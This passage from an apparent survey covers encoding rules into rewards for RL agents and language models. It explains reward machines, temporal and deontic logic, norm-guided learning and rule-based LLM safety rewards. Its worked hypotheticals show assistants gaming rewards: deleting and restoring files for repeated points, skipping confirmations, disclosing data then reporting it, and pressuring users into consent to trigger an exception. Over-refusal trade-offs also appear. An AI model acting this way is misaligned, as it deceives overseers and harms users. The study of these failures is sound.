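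The ranking reversed on a second task, where the robot had to pass several milestones to reach a distant point and earned a reward only at the end. Separate policies did best because each milestone gave them its own signal. Counterfactual experience was unreliable because no state of the machine offered a reward until the robot had covered the whole distance.

### Shaping the reward

Both points matter when rewards are rare, and so does a third technique, potential-based shaping. It gives each state u of the machine a number Φ(u), called its potential, and changes the reward to:

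shaped reward = reward + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so the best policies stay the same.

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the machine alone. In their example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. It gets a reward of 1 for delivering it, and γ is 0.9. The potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 once it has it, and 0 at the end of the run. The agent earns 0.09 for each step without the coffee and 0.1 for each step with it, which encourages it to fetch the coffee.

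Breaking a decoration also ends the run, so it earns 0.9 or 1.0. The researchers point out this oddity and explain that the theorem behind shaping requires every end state to have the same potential. This reward does no harm in an endless run, because an agent that wanders forever also earns 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.9. But if a developer cuts runs off after five steps and ignores any later reward, wandering earns only 0.37, and an agent that can't reach the coffee in time does better by breaking a decoration. A developer who shapes the reward for a prohibition should check this case.

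In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning on small grids, with or without counterfactual experience. It didn't help on tasks with continuous measurements.

### What a finite machine can't remember

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. The reward can therefore depend on the history only through a regular language, the kind of pattern that a regular expression describes. This covers sequences, loops and conditions, but not unlimited counting. For example, if at most ten confirmations can be outstanding, eleven counting states and a "breached" state are enough to express the rule "never delete more files than the user has confirmed". Without such a limit, no reward machine can express this rule.

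Programs can translate many LTL formulas into reward machines, but ordinary LTL describes runs that never end. On such a run, a program can detect a breach of Rule B immediately but can never confirm compliance, because the next step could always break the rule. No finite part of a run can show whether "eventually the disk stays tidy forever" is true or false.

### Which LTL rules an agent can learn with a guarantee

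Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied when a learning algorithm can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow with the size of the environment and the precision required, but the guarantee must hold in every environment. They proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "No deletion in the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never delete" and "eventually confirm" don't.

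To see why, suppose an assistant must run one of two clean-up scripts at every step, forever. One is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting an unconfirmed file each time it runs. Over an endless run, the unsafe script will eventually breach Rule B, so choosing the safe script satisfies the rule with probability 1 and choosing the unsafe one satisfies it with probability 0. But if the assistant tries the unsafe script 100,000 times, there's a 90% chance that no unconfirmed file is deleted, and the assistant can then only guess which script is safe.

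More testing would help if the assistant knew how rare the fault was. For the pairs of environments in their proof, where the revealing event has probability p, Yang and colleagues show that any algorithm needs at least this many samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be even smaller, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. The researchers also ran existing LTL learning algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and these needed more samples as p fell.

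Assuming a lower limit on p avoids the theorem. So does limiting the length of the run, which suits an assistant whose sessions end anyway. Over 1,000 steps, the bad script breaches Rule B with a probability of only 0.1%. Because the rule hardly distinguishes the two scripts over so short a run, an algorithm can now guarantee a policy within 0.1 percentage points of the best, but it may still choose the bad script.

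### Discounting distant breaches

A third way is to change what the formula means. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the operators of LTL but gives less weight to distant events. With a discount of λ and steps counted from 0, "always" has a value of 1 − λⁿ instead of 0 if the first breach comes at step n, and "eventually" has a value of λⁿ if the event first happens at step n.

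Alur and colleagues prove that an agent can learn any such formula with a guarantee, provided every discount is below 1. The price is that a late breach hardly counts. The table gives λⁿ, the amount by which a breach lowers the value of "always":

| First breach | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| Step 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.951 |
| Step 500 | under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.606 |

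Suppose an assistant can save effort worth 0.01 now by not asking for a confirmation, and this leads to a breach 50 steps later. At a discount of λ = 0.9, the penalty for the breach is only 0.005, so the assistant earns more reward overall by not asking. A λ closer to 1 gives late breaches more weight, but the guarantee then requires more experience. At λ = 1, the logic is ordinary LTL again, and no guarantee is possible.

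Discounting also leads to compromises between demands that can't all be met. Suppose the instruction is "never delete an unconfirmed file, and eventually free up the disk", but the user never confirms and the only way to free the disk is to delete a file. Under ordinary LTL every policy fails equally. Under discounted LTL, the value of an "and" is the lower of its two parts' values, which here are 1 − λⁿ for keeping the rule until step n and λⁿ for freeing the disk at that step. At λ = 0.9 the best policy obeys the rule for seven steps and then deletes the file, for a value of 0.48. Someone who wanted a strict prohibition would be unlikely to accept this, and would have to specify that the prohibition takes priority.

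If every operator in the formula has the same discount, a reward machine can express the formula exactly. If the discounts differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

### Machines with clocks

The stricter Rule B, under which a confirmation expires after 60 seconds, needs a machine that can measure time. In August 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues showed how to build one for any STL formula. Their rule about returning to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to either side illustrates the method.

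The construction first translates the formula into an automaton with a clock. When the agent reaches either side, the automaton splits into two copies, one that checks for further visits and one that starts its clock at 0. If the agent gets back before the clock passes 30, the second copy moves to an accepting state and stays there. Otherwise, it moves to a rejecting state. Every copy has to succeed. Where the formula contains alternatives, the agent chooses one as an extra action.

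The machine's memory is a list of clock readings, each with a probability for every state of the automaton. The probabilities allow for measurement error, so in the paper's worked example an agent exactly on the edge of a region counts as half inside it. At each step the reward is a small constant r times the total probability of the accepting states. Each accepting step multiplies all later rewards by 1 − r, so a run that spends every step in accepting states earns r + r(1 − r) + … = 1.

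Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The converse does not hold, because any step outside the accepting states lowers the return. In the experiments, the agent had to visit both sides first, so it couldn't start in an accepting state, and no policy could reach a return of exactly 1. The proof doesn't cover lower returns, even 0.99, so the guarantee did not apply to these experiments.

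Without the time limit, agents trained with the machines quickly learned to satisfy the formula in every test run. With the time limit, they still did far better than agents trained on robustness. A simplified machine, which treats each measurement as either inside or outside, had almost the same satisfaction rate but usually smaller margins, so rewarding the margin doesn't explain the higher satisfaction rate. The machine's memory or its steadier rewards could explain it, but the comparison with robustness changed both at once.

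The memory list needs one entry for every open deadline, and the researchers limited it to 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine drops new deadlines and the agent permanently loses the reward attached to them.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues prefer to write the machine by hand and use STL only to detect events, such as "the car has kept a safe distance for the last few seconds". They argue that automatic translation produces large automata in which people can't recognise the original task. This is a drawback for written rules, because the rule's author should be able to check the machine.

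### Machines written by language models

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the whole reward machine from a description of the task. The model produces the states and transitions, Python code to detect the events, and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up the blue key". A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can step in.

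With reward machines generated by GPT-4o, agents solved three long key-and-door puzzles that all the other methods failed to solve. In a world similar to Minecraft, they also learned to mine a diamond, which requires getting wood, stone and iron first. The ordinary agents were rewarded only at the end, so much of the advantage probably comes from having any intermediate rewards. In a separate test, an agent trained on up to ten tasks at once kept a high success rate only when it received both the machine's rewards and the instruction for the current state. With the rewards alone, it struggled because it didn't know which stage it was in.

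People had to correct several machines. One draft for a key-and-door puzzle had no transition for an agent that picks up the key and then drops it, so the machine stayed in the state for having the key. The machine for Rule B above has the same fault. If the user confirms and then writes "wait, keep that file", the machine stays in "confirmed" and gives a reward of +1 for the deletion. To fix this, the designer has to add an event for withdrawing a confirmation. Another draft gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot tasks, the rewards led the agent to grasp an object and never move it.

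Creus Castanver and colleagues also give conditions under which the extra rewards don't change the best policy. The rewards around any loop through the machine must not add up to more than zero, and the final reward must exceed everything an agent could collect without finishing. In the corrected key puzzle, picking up the key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1. The machine for Rule B breaks the first condition, because an assistant could delete a file, restore it, get another confirmation and delete it again for another point. Taking the point back when someone restores the file would bring that loop's total to zero.

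For 1,000 further tasks, another language model judged the machines, and nobody checked them by hand. According to those judgments, larger models wrote correct machines much more reliably than smaller ones.

### When the event detector is wrong

A reward machine is only as reliable as the labelling function that detects its events, and for Rule B, *confirm* is the hard event to detect.

Suppose a detector recognises 95% of real confirmations and wrongly reports one for 5% of other messages. If 2% of messages are confirmations, Bayes' rule gives:

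0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.28

Nearly three out of four reported confirmations are false. The machine's memory makes this worse, because a single false report moves it to "confirmed", where it stays until the next deletion. Over 20 messages without a confirmation, the probability of at least one false report is 64%.

Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, keep a probability for each state instead of a single current state. After one reported confirmation, the machine would be in "confirmed" with probability 0.28 and "unconfirmed" with probability 0.72. Deleting the file then has an expected reward of 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44, so the assistant should ask again. The calculation treats separate reports as independent evidence, but a detector that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it the same way again.

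In the experiments, agents in the coffee-and-office world learned the reward machine itself from unreliable sensors. When only the sensors for the first event were unreliable, the agents mostly did about as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine, except on the harder tasks with the most noise. When all the sensors were unreliable, the method worked when at least about 75% of detections were correct. At 50%, training didn't finish within 24 hours.

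The simpler approach is to accept an event whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. Every detection in this experiment was 80% certain, so a threshold accepted either all of them or none. A threshold of 0.7 worked, but with a threshold of 0.9 the agents missed every event and learned nothing. Parać and colleagues also assumed that the environment reports correctly whether each run succeeded. For Rule B there may be no such report, because success depends on whether the user really confirmed.

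### Machines that allow only one good plan

A reward machine can also be too strict. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has to build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. If a planning program finds the iron bridge first and builds the machine from that plan, the agent gets no reward for a rope bridge, even when it is next to the grass and the toolshed. The best policy for the machine may therefore not be the best policy for the task.

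They solve this by building the machine from every plan that reaches the goal. They prove that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under one built from any single plan, and their agents also earned more on three crafting tasks. Finding every plan can take exponential memory, but they expect this to be manageable because the planner uses a short list of abstract actions.

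For a rule like Rule B, a machine that requires the sequence "ask, receive a confirmation, delete" wrongly withholds the reward when a user confirms without being asked. But if the goal is only "the file is gone", the full set of plans includes deleting it without asking, and the most permissive machine will allow that breach unless the designer writes the prohibition into the description of the actions.

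### Does the agent keep track of the state?

If the agent doesn't receive the machine's state, it has to infer it from the events. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether reward alone teaches an agent to do this. The agent saw a sequence of symbols and chose about half of them itself. Each symbol moved a hidden automaton from one state to another, and the agent earned a reward if the automaton ended in an accepting state. Allchin used a simple classifier to try to read the automaton's state from the network's internal activity.

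The classifier's success on 153 randomly generated automata depended on the automata's structure. In a permutation automaton, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent must always remember the past. The networks failed to track the state in 86 of 103 such automata, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Similar networks learned the states almost perfectly when they trained on the correct answers, so the networks had the capacity to track them.

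Most of the agents that lost track of the state also earned little reward. The median reward among these 106 agents was 48% of the best possible, and only two reached 85%. Other agents tracked the state well but still chose poor actions.

Rule B isn't in the harder group, because *confirm* leads to "confirmed" from both "unconfirmed" and "confirmed". It would be if the user had a button that switched permission on and off, since the agent would have to remember whether the number of clicks was odd or even. Even for Rule B, the training data can make it unnecessary to track confirmation. If every user in training confirms by the third message, an assistant that always deletes after the third message earns the full reward, but it will also delete a file when a later user hasn't confirmed.

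## Setting the penalty, with priorities, exceptions and duties after a breach

Suppose an assistant earns a task reward of 5 for answering a request that it should decline under Rule A, and loses 1 for the breach. Answering nets 4 and declining earns 0, so the best policy breaks the rule every time. A finite penalty prevents a breach only when it is larger than the reward gained by the breach. With a penalty of 6, the best policy declines this request but still breaks the rule to answer one with a reward of 8.

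A penalty's deterrent effect depends on its average size per breach. If the program that detects breaches misses 60% of them, a penalty of 10 averages only 4, and answering again earns more reward than not answering. Discounting also reduces any penalty that arrives late.

### Weights, limits and strict priority

Imagine that training can produce three policies. One declines every request, with a task reward of 0 and no breaches. A careful one earns 80 and breaches Rule A on 0.1% of requests. An eager one earns 90 and breaches it on 10%. The designer's method determines which of them wins:

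| Method | Setting | Winning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight per percentage point of breaches | 0.5 | Eager |
| Fixed weight per percentage point of breaches | 5 | Careful |
| Fixed weight per percentage point of breaches | 1,000 | Declines everything |
| Limit on the breach rate | 10% | Eager |
| Limit on the breach rate | 1% | Careful |
| Strict priority for compliance | – | Declines everything |

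A fixed weight is the simplest method, but the designer has to guess it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a proof that a large enough finite weight has the same effect as strict priority, as long as some policy minimises the penalty from every starting situation. In that paper, any weight above 800 is enough.

A limit replaces the weight with a multiplier λ that training adjusts:

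score = task reward − λ · (breach rate − limit)

After each batch, λ rises if the breach rate is above the limit and falls if it is below, but never goes under 0. Training therefore finds the value of λ itself, which for the 1% limit is about 1.0 per percentage point. The limit also permits breaches up to that rate, so if the assistant can mix policies, the best mixture uses the eager policy about 9% of the time, which brings the breach rate up to exactly 1%. With a limit of 0, λ never falls and keeps rising as long as breaches occur.

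Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, switched between two gradients instead of using a multiplier. Their simulated drone had to carry hazardous material to a hospital and avoid a playground with a probability of at least 75%. Training followed the gradient that raised this probability when it was below 75%, and the gradient of the task reward otherwise. The probability hovered around 75%, and the drone's expected utility was almost 120, compared with 142 for the policy that ignored the playground. Following the average of the two gradients made the drone avoid the playground almost always, but utility fell to just under 110. Switching gave higher utility than averaging because the drone avoided the playground only about as often as required.

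*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) also keeps the task and the constraint separate, and accepts a change of action only if the constraint stays satisfied. The paper proves that its method ends with a policy that no single change of action can improve, though a better policy may require several changes at once. In one test with only six states, the method found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at the most favourable exploration setting.

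Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, compares policies on compliance first and uses task performance only to break ties. It needs no weight, but the smallest difference in risk outweighs any amount of useful work. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that stays in the garage because its top priority is to avoid collisions and every trip carries some risk.

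One method softens the ordering by giving each rank b times the weight of the one below. With b = 10 and two ranked rules, the task has a weight of 1, the lower rule 10 and the higher rule 100. In the reported experiments, raising b towards strict priority improved results on the higher rule only marginally, while violations of the lower rule increased significantly.

### Why "must" is not the same as "is true"

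Rule A makes declining an obligation, but the scores in earlier sections treat *decline* as a fact that should be true. Deontic logic distinguishes *p* being true from *p* being obligatory, which it writes as O *p*. A prohibition, F *p*, is an obligation not to do *p*, O ¬*p*. A permission, P *p*, means that *p* is not prohibited, ¬O ¬*p*. When the assistant gives out a private address, *decline* is false but O *decline* is still true, and the answer is a breach only because both hold.

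Duties also differ from facts in what can be inferred from them. If you mailed a letter, then you mailed it or burned it. Standard deontic logic, the earliest system, applies the same inference to duties, so "you must mail the letter" implies "you must mail the letter or burn it". *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses this puzzle, known as Ross's paradox. An agent rewarded for meeting the derived obligation could earn the reward by burning the letter.

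Obligations can also have exceptions. Suppose the person whose data it is has consented to the disclosure:

*private* ⇒ O *decline*

*private* ∧ *consent* ⇒ P ¬*decline*

The permission overrides the obligation. A designer could instead change the antecedent to *private* ∧ ¬*consent*, but would then have to rewrite the rule for every new exception.

To rank conflicting obligations, Hatschka and colleagues give each one a level and a weight. A breach at a higher level outweighs any number of breaches at lower levels. Within a level the weights add up, so breaching three minor duties can count as much as breaching one major duty.

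### Norm-guided reinforcement learning

Neufeld lets a theorem prover decide when to apply the penalty. At each step, a program lists the facts of the situation and adds the norms in defeasible deontic logic. The prover then checks whether they forbid the agent's action. The result is the non-compliance function:

R(s, a) = p if the norms forbid action a in situation s, and 0 otherwise

Here p is negative. The agent learns separate estimates of future penalties and future task reward, and combines them using a fixed weight or strict priority.

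Neufeld proves that the size of p doesn't affect which policies minimise the total penalty, because doubling p doubles the total for every policy. Under strict priority, the designer can therefore choose any p. With a fixed weight, the designer still has to decide how heavily to penalise violations, because halving p only doubles the weight needed.

The test was a small version of the game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects food in a maze and can earn 200 extra points by eating a ghost. The regulative norm was that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Constitutive norms added that eating a person isn't benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. In some tests, a supervisor also blocked forbidden actions during play:

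| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without norms | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Trained without norms, with supervisor | 46.6% | 0 |
| Norm-guided, with supervisor | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The fixed weight and strict priority gave identical results. The supervisor prevented violations but badly hurt the performance of an agent that hadn't learned to plan around the norms, so supervision and learning work best together. In a larger maze, where the agent had to rely on approximate estimates, strict priority made it stay at its starting point, where it couldn't break any norm.

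Neufeld then added a permission to eat blue ghosts. In the small maze, the agent went back to eating them as often as it would without norms. In the larger maze, which also had an orange ghost, the permission had no effect at first, because the agent's inputs recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. With a separate input for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game. Similarly, a model can't learn the consent exception to Rule A if its input doesn't show whether the person consented.

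### Duties after a breach

If the assistant has already disclosed someone's data, a sensible rulebook would require it to say so and not repeat the data. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once another duty has been broken. Hatschka and colleagues warn against treating such an obligation as an exception, because that partly cancels the original duty. Rule A would become "you may disclose private data if you admit it".

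The standard test case is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man must go and help his neighbours, and he must tell them he is coming if he goes. If he doesn't go, he must not tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. Here is the same puzzle for Rule A:

1. The assistant must not disclose the data.
2. It must be the case that if the assistant doesn't disclose the data, it doesn't report a disclosure.
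3. If the assistant discloses the data, it must report the disclosure.
4. The assistant discloses the data.

These statements are compatible, and none follows from the others. But in standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 imply that the assistant must not report a disclosure, while lines 3 and 4 imply that it must. We can remove the contradiction by changing line 2 to "if the assistant doesn't disclose the data, it must not report a disclosure". However, the new line 2 follows from line 4 alone, because line 4 makes its "if" clause false. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses a theorem prover to check different formalisations of the puzzle for contradictions and for lines that follow from the others.

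*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) attributes the difficulty to a logic that classes situations only as ideal or non-ideal. Once the data is disclosed, the situation stays non-ideal whatever the assistant does next. The logic needs at least three levels, from best to worst: no disclosure, a disclosure that the assistant reports, and a disclosure that it hides.

A flat penalty has the same fault. Suppose again that disclosing the data earns 5. These are the total rewards under three penalty schemes:

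| Behaviour | 8 for any breach, charged once | 4 for disclosing, 4 for hiding it | 8 for disclosing, 4 for hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclose and report | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| Disclose and hide | −3 | −3 | −7 |

The flat penalty of 8 makes declining the best policy, but an assistant that has already disclosed the data gains nothing by reporting the disclosure. Splitting the 8 into a penalty of 4 for disclosing and another 4 for failing to report gives it a reason to report, but the best policy is then to disclose the data and report it afterward. To avoid this, the penalty for disclosing must by itself exceed the gain from disclosing, as in the last column. A bonus for reporting can bring the problem back. With a penalty of 8 for disclosing and a bonus of 4 for reporting, disclosing and then reporting again earns +1. Each repeated disclosure also needs its own penalty,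 which the reward machine for Rule B lacks.

Neufeld acknowledges that norm-guided learning can give an agent that breaches a duty the same penalty whether or not it fulfils the fallback duty. Suppose an agent must do *a*, or failing that *b*, but could also do *c*. It can take only one action at a time, so the obligation to do *a* forbids both *b* and *c*, and they get the same penalty.

Conflicts between norms are another limit. When a stronger norm overrides a weaker one, an agent gets no penalty for breaking the weaker one. That seems right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but an agent whose own actions created the conflict also avoids the penalty.

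### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt is an add-on that gives an agent extra rewards for satisfying temporal formulas. With a conditional norm, the agent also satisfies the formula whenever the condition doesn't apply, so it can collect more reward by prolonging the run. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore penalise violations instead. This follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 proposal to explain an obligation through the sanction for violating it. Each norm has its own automaton, which resets after a violation so that the agent is penalised again for the next one. A duty that arises after a breach is another norm with its own penalty.

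The designer still had to find the penalties by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, showed how to calculate them from a priority order. Their algorithm computes the policies that are best for some set of weights, picks the one that the order favours, and finds the smallest weights that make it win. They tested it on a simulated merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market:

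| Test | Norm | Calculated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Reach the market before sunset (top priority) | 15.5 |
| Conflict | Avoid dangerous areas | 57.5 |
| Duty after a breach | Avoid dangerous areas | 2.9 |
| Duty after a breach | If bandits attack there, hand over the goods | 67.7 |

These penalties reflect how much is needed to change the merchant's behaviour, not how serious each breach is. Handing over the goods is expensive, so the penalty for breaching that duty has to be 23 times as large as the one for entering the area. The top-priority norm has the smaller penalty in its test, probably because going to the market also earns money.

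In the test of the duty after a breach, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. But the environment forced it through the first, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would choose to break a rule and then make amends. Even on this small map, the calculation for the two conflicting norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

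The 2026 version uses neural networks and searches for good penalties instead of calculating them. Neufeld and colleagues gave Pac-Man three norms: eat a ghost before reaching a score of 100, never eat ghosts, and after eating one, stop for a turn. An agent trained without norms ate 3.64 ghosts per game and failed to stop after 3.39 of them. The best agent trained with all three norms ate 1.10, close to the one ghost that the first norm required, and failed to stop only 0.003 times per game. It won 90% of its games. Stopping loses only about one point, though, so this is weak evidence that agents would learn a duty that sacrifices much more reward, such as admitting a mistake.

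The search tried 100 sets of penalties and trained five policies for each. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy, which comes to 2,500 hours on one processor core. The learning algorithm also mattered a lot. With only the two conflicting norms, one standard algorithm won 82% of games and another won 18%.

### Norm avoidance

An agent may also get around a rule by making an exception apply. Under Rule A with the consent exception, an assistant that earns rewards for answering could keep messaging the person until they agree to the disclosure. Training can lower an antecedent by changing the model's estimate of the facts, but here the agent changes the facts themselves. No penalty for breaking the rule, however large, can prevent this, because the agent doesn't break it.

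Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. In an earlier Pac-Man experiment, the agent could eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence, which gave it a reason to approach orange ghosts.

In the formal definition, a norm is "defeated" when an exception overrides it. An agent avoids a norm if it acts against a defeated norm without one of these excuses:

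- An outside event defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant route to its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have left the norm in force.

As printed, the definition requires both excuses, but the test cases accept either one.

Alcaraz proposes three methods that pursue objectives in strict order of priority. Lex first minimises violations, then minimises actions against norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises reward. Before maximising reward, Lex-C also tries to reach as many goals as possible and to comply even with norms that outside events have defeated. Lex-O works like Lex-C but excuses an agent that defeated a norm while pursuing another goal by a compliant route.

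The six test environments are small and have no randomness. This table shows which methods behaved correctly in each:

| Situation | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked, and there is no detour | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but there is a detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| A household may buy extra energy only if its share falls short, so it takes too little | no | yes | yes | yes |
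| The same, but it can take less in order to help its neighbours | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late, so it waits at a stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but waiting also serves a crowded stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O's perfect score is less impressive because the environments were built from the same factors as its definition: who defeated the norm, whether a compliant route exists and whether the agent has a second goal. The second goal is also a weak point, so the designer has to decide carefully what counts as a goal. For example, a household that shares energy with its neighbours gets permission to buy more, and Lex-O accepts this whether or not the neighbours needed the energy.

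Strict priority could again make an agent too cautious in environments with randomness. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin for designers who accept some risk. The methods also consider only how an agent's actions affect its own norms, so two agents could each create the exception that the other needs.

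## Using written rules and constitutions to train large language models

Developers of large language models seldom write formulas. They write a sentence such as Rule A, and a program or another language model judges whether an answer complies. Here are the main methods, ordered by how much of a formula's structure the training signal keeps:

| Method | What training uses | What remains of the formula |
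|---|---|---|
| Program | An exact check of the answer | Its truth value |
| Rule-based rewards | A grader's verdict on each proposition, combined by rules | Propositions and connectives, as probabilities |
| Weighted rubric | A grader's verdict on each item, added up | Propositions only |
| Constitutional AI | A model's choice between two answers | An order from better to worse |
| Training on the text | The wording of a constitution, and examples based on it | The written rule itself |

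A grader is a language model that judges whether a proposition is true of another model's answer.

### Programs that check an instruction

A short program can check some instructions exactly. One example is "write in more than 400 words", from IFEval, a collection of instructions that *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) draws on. The program counts the words and gives a reward of 1 if there are more than 400 and 0 otherwise, so the reward equals the truth value of the constraint.

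Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, used a fixed program to reward models that read images and text together. The model first labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe. Then it answers or refuses, and the program computes:

reward = format × (0.5 × labels + 0.5 × behaviour)

The format score is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The labels score is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. The behaviour score is 1 only if that label is right and the model also refuses or answers as it should. The format score multiplies the rest of the reward, so an output with a broken layout earns 0 whatever else it gets right. Training with this reward raised the safety score of a 4-billion-parameter model on one jailbreak test from 88.1 to 99.6. The share of harmless requests it refused fell slightly, from 27.0% to 24.3%.

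The arithmetic is exact, but it relies on inexact checks of whether each proposition is true. The program detects refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". If applied to Rule A, it would count "Sorry for the wait! She lives at 14 Mill Lane" as a refusal. The correct safety labels came from GPT-5, which scored each example from 0 to 10, and Rong and colleagues discarded the examples with middling scores. The model therefore trained on few of the cases where people would be most likely to disagree about the rule.

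### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Most rules about behaviour need a judge that can understand a whole answer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this at OpenAI, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. The models they used are now old, but the method is still a clear example of using logic in a language model's reward.

The written policy sorted requests into three types. Some called for a hard refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Requests about self-harm called for a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's feelings. The rest were harmless, and the model was supposed to comply. The reward then takes five steps:

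1. Researchers break the policy into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language".
2. A grader reads the request and the answer, and replies "yes" or "no" to each relevant proposition. Its probability of writing "yes" serves as the probability that the proposition is true.
3. Rules combine the propositions into five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". The program multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define a class, then rescales the results so that the five classes add up to 1.
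4. The program adds a weighted sum of all these probabilities to the reward from an ordinary model of helpfulness.
5. A fitting procedure chooses the weights so that the total reward ranks answers as the policy does.

With φᵢ for the probabilities and wᵢ for the weights, step 4 is:

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

Step 5 uses a hinge loss. For two answers to the same request, where the policy ranks *a* above *b*, the loss is:

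max(0, 1 + total reward of *b* − total reward of *a*)

This is zero once *a* leads by at least 1. The comparisons came from about 6,700 requests with four machine-written answers each, and fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

#### What multiplication and addition do to the rules

The multiplication in step 3 assumes independence, as semantic loss does. Suppose someone asks for a neighbour's address and the assistant replies, "I can't give out addresses, but it's the blue house by the station." The grader can't tell whether the last part gives away the address. Either the answer discloses the data and doesn't really decline, or it declines and discloses nothing, so the grader gives "declines" and "discloses" 0.5 each.

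The class "declines without disclosing" should have a probability of 0.5. Multiplication gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it also assigns probability to an answer that both declines and discloses. If the only other class is "discloses", with 0.5, rescaling turns the two into 0.33 and 0.67. The assistant is then treated as twice as likely to have disclosed as not, although the grader was evenly split. The fitted weights can correct some of this error, but the same weights apply to answers whose propositions really are independent.

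The addition in step 4 has a more serious effect on a prohibition. Suppose that, for a request for private data, declining has a helpfulness reward of 1 and disclosing has 4, and the only rule is a penalty of *w* for disclosing. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 + 4 − *w* − 1), which reaches zero at *w* = 4. Disclosing then has a total reward of 0 and declining has 1, as the policy requires. But the weight was fitted only to offset the helpfulness rewards of breaches in the fitting data. If disclosing has a helpfulness reward of 7 on the next request, the totals are 3 and 1, and training favours disclosing.

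Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, and then the same weights multiplied by ten. These are the results for medium-sized models. (The paper's appendix seems to swap the two column headings, so the table follows the description in its text.)

| Reward | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
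| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| With fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| With hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| With hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% |

Larger weights bought more compliance and more needless refusals, which is the trade-off that any penalty involves.

#### Results

The main comparison used models about the size of GPT-4, with people judging the answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns:

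| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Safety data from human annotators | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

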